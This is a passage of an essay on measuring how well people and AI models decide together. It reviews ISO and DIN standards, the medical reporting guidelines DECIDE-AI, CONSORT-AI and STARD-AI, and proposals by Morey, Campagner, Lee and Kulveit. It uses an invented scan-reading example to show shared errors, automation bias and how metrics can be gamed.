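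*Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (ISO/IEC TS 4213, 2022) is the main international document on evaluating classifiers. It warns that accuracy alone can be misleading. For example, if 95% of scans are healthy, a model that calls every scan healthy is 95% accurate. To address this, it offers other measures of the model, such as precision, recall and the area under the ROC curve. None of its headings mentions calibration or users, and its clause on baselines covers what to compare a model with.

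One of its statistical tests could still be useful for teams. The McNemar test compares two classifiers on the same cases by counting those that only one of them gets right. If one of the classifiers is the reader, these counts are the opportunity (60 scans here) and the risk (110 scans). But the test only helps decide which of the two is more accurate, and it ignores the 90 scans they both get wrong.

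ISO confirmed the document as current in 2025 and is preparing a replacement, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*. The draft covers more tasks, but its stated subject is still the performance of AI models. A related standard on the quality of AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059, includes qualities such as whether users can control the system, which is different from whether they use it well.

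ISO and its partner organisation, the IEC, also have three projects that are closer to the subject:

- DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is the German listing of a draft whose public enquiry closed in February 2026. As the title indicates, it will contain guidance.
- DIN's *Framework for human-machine teaming* lists a project that began in April 2025 and has reached the stage of a committee draft.
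- ISO's *Requirements and guidance for the organizational implementation of human-machine teaming* is the only one of the three described as setting requirements. DIN gives its starting date as June 2026, so publication is probably some way off.

The third could require organisations to test their teams, but it is about how to introduce teaming, so it could just as easily lead to rules on roles and training.

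### What medical papers should report

Reporting guidelines list what authors should include in a paper. Many medical journals expect authors to follow them, but the guidelines do not require anyone to run a particular study.

DECIDE-AI (2022), a reporting guideline for small, early studies of AI in clinical use, comes closest to covering the measures in the earlier sections. Authors should report how often users agreed with the AI, when and why they departed from its recommendations, and whether they changed their minds because of it. The guideline also covers errors by the system or its users, and how users' performance changes with experience. Authors need to report results for a comparison group only if the study had one.

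Agreement between the reader and the model is easy to misread unless the paper also shows which of them was right. In the invented example, the reader agrees with the model on 83% of scans unaided and on 93% with the display. The 93% consists of 810 scans that both get right and 120 that both get wrong. A paper could report the 93%, as the guideline recommends, without revealing that shared errors had risen from 90 to 120.

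For randomised trials, CONSORT-AI (2020) recommends that authors explain how the AI's output contributed to decisions and report any analysis of its errors, or justify not having done one. A trial that compares clinicians using AI with clinicians working as usual provides a team result and an unaided baseline. It usually has no group in which the AI decides alone, so it can't show complementarity.

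STARD-AI (2025) applies to studies of diagnostic accuracy, including those that test a model by itself. It extends STARD 2015, which calls for a table of the test's results against the reference answers and a description of any analysis of how accuracy varied. Separate tables for the reader and the model would give both error rates, but would not show how many cases both got wrong. To show that, authors would need to publish a single table that combines the reader's and the model's results case by case.

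### Four proposals

Morey and colleagues want developers to test teams separately on cases where the AI does well, struggles and fails, a method they call Joint Activity Testing. In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine*, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for the patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted risk of an emergency, with notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both.

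When the predictions were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference. The AI did poorly on some cases that participants found easy on their own, so the two looked complementary when tested separately. But the misleading predictions made participants get those easy cases wrong too.

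These percentages describe the extremes, and ten cases can't show how often a hospital would meet either one. The results are more useful combined with the model's error rate. In the invented example, the display raises the reader's accuracy by 8.2 percentage points where the model is right and lowers it by 20 points where the model is wrong. If both effects stayed the same, the display would raise overall accuracy only if the model was right on more than about 71% of scans. A hospital with unusual patients could use that figure, but not the overall gain of 4 points, to decide whether the display was safe to adopt.

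In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) propose measures of how AI changes decisions and argue that agreement rates and counts of changed answers are not enough. They applied these measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. Agreement between people and AI reached 81%, but the effect on decision quality varied widely.

Their measures combine the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer. Self-anchoring compares the odds that a person keeps a wrong answer despite correct advice with the odds that the advice leads them to correct it. In the study of MRI scans it was 6.94, so the clinicians missed many chances to benefit from the AI. The reader with the new display keeps 40 wrong answers and corrects 70, which gives about 0.55. The automation bias ratio compares giving up right answers after wrong advice with keeping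 them. This reader did each 30 times, for a ratio of 1.

Researchers can use the same data to build the joint outcomes table before and after advice. Campagner and colleagues also count it as a good response if a person's confidence rises when the person and the AI are both right, or falls when both are wrong. This checks whether confidence moves in the right direction, but it does not test calibration. Someone whose confidence in a wrong answer falls from 99% to 95% has responded well by this standard but is still far too confident.

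The other two proposals are broader and less specific. Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, groups measures into outcomes, reliance behaviour, safety signals and learning over time. Lee wants to calculate these measures from records of what people do with a system instead of asking people how much they trust it. This would make testing cheaper after deployment. However, ordinary records do not include a person's unaided answer unless the software collects it before showing the AI's advice. Lee's stated concern is calibrated reliance on the AI, not calibrated confidence in the final answer.

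Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that benchmarks that pit AI against people steer developers towards replacing workers. They point out that tests of whether AI could help someone build a bioweapon already measure a person and an AI together, and they want beneficial uses tested the same way. Their measures cover the team's results, the effects on the person (such as learning and mental effort), and how smoothly the two work together.

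| Proposal | Error correlation | Calibration of final confidence | Decision variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morey and colleagues | Partly, through results when the AI is right and when it is wrong | No | No |
| Campagner and colleagues | Mostly, since the data contain the joint outcomes | Partly, through the direction of changes in confidence | No |
| Lee | Partly, through recovery from errors | No, only calibration of reliance | No, only change over time |
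| Kulveit and colleagues | Partly, through recovery from mistakes | No, only appropriate reliance | Partly, through stability across conditions |

Decision variance is the most neglected of the three. Campagner and colleagues compare groups such as specialists and trainees, and Kulveit and colleagues want to know whether performance is stable across conditions. Neither checks whether two people with the same case and the same advice reach the same decision. Morey and colleagues have suitable data, with hundreds of participants rating the same few cases, but their testing rules do not include this comparison.

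### Should the measures be compulsory?

The best argument for common reporting rules is that the existing evidence has gaps. Most of the generative AI results that Vaccaro and colleagues collected didn't include a test of the AI alone, so they can't show complementarity. Researchers also lack a common set of tests. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) compared 12 earlier surveys of the field and judged that only two fully covered metrics and none fully covered testbeds, the shared environments for experiments. They call for academia, industry and government to jointly develop standard benchmarks.

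The most common objection to testing human–AI teams is cost. Morey and colleagues concede that their tests are slower and more expensive than automated tests of a model, and need considerable expertise. Frequent updates make this worse, because a team result applies only to the version of the model that people used.

Kulveit and colleagues propose limiting the cost with three levels of testing. Developers would first test the model alone, then with simulated users, and recruit real people only when a system is close to deployment or a new field needs a baseline. Simulated users are a poor substitute for real people on these measures, though. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that AI simulations probably understate people's biases, fatigue and diversity. Bias and fatigue can make people follow wrong advice or judge the same case differently on different days, so a simulated test could make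 a team look safer and more consistent than it is.

A requirement to report results creates much less work than a requirement to run new studies. Researchers who already collect people's and models' answers to the same cases can publish the joint counts with almost no extra effort.

Some decisions have no reference answer. Nobody may ever learn whether a rejected job applicant would have done well, so a rule that required measuring joint errors for every high-risk system would be impossible to follow in some fields. A rule on decision variance could still be followed, because a noise audit needs no reference answers. It is therefore odd that the European texts, which cover many decisions of this kind, give variance so little attention.

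Fields also differ in which errors matter and how many cases they can collect, which is a good reason to avoid universal thresholds. For example, the limit on joint failures that Amoei and colleagues suggested would be hard to apply where cases are few, because even a pair with independent errors can exceed it by chance in a small audit. A general standard could define the terms, specify which tables to publish, and leave the limits to medical, financial or border authorities.

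The most serious danger is that people will try to score well on a measure rather than make better decisions. If regulators rewarded agreement between users, a company could score well by designing a display that leads everyone to copy the model. The display in the invented example makes readers agree more often but also share more errors. Rewarding disagreement with the model would be no better, since reviewers could reject correct advice to show their independence.

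Even the measures of shared error can give a worse system a better score. Suppose the provider of the example's model reversed 10% of the model's answers at random. The table shows the result for the unaided reader and the altered model.

| | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 85% | 78% |
| Phi | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Oracle gain | 6 points | 10.8 points |
| Accuracy of a perfect chooser | 91% | 90.8% |

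Phi falls and the oracle gain nearly doubles, although the model is worse and even a perfect chooser would do slightly less well. The oracle gain rises mainly because the better member is now the reader, at 80%, which lowers the baseline. A regulator who saw only phi or the oracle gain would therefore prefer the altered model. The four counts would show that the number of scans the reader and the model both get right had fallen from 740 to 672. Kulveit and colleagues similarly say that researchers must validate measures taken from records of people's behaviour before training AI systems to improve those measures.

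Requiring companies to disclose the counts, along with people's stated confidence and the agreement between them, is therefore less risky than requiring a score. Companies could still abuse this by choosing easy cases or unusually careful participants, so rules would need to cover how they choose both, as the FDA's guidance already does for reader studies.
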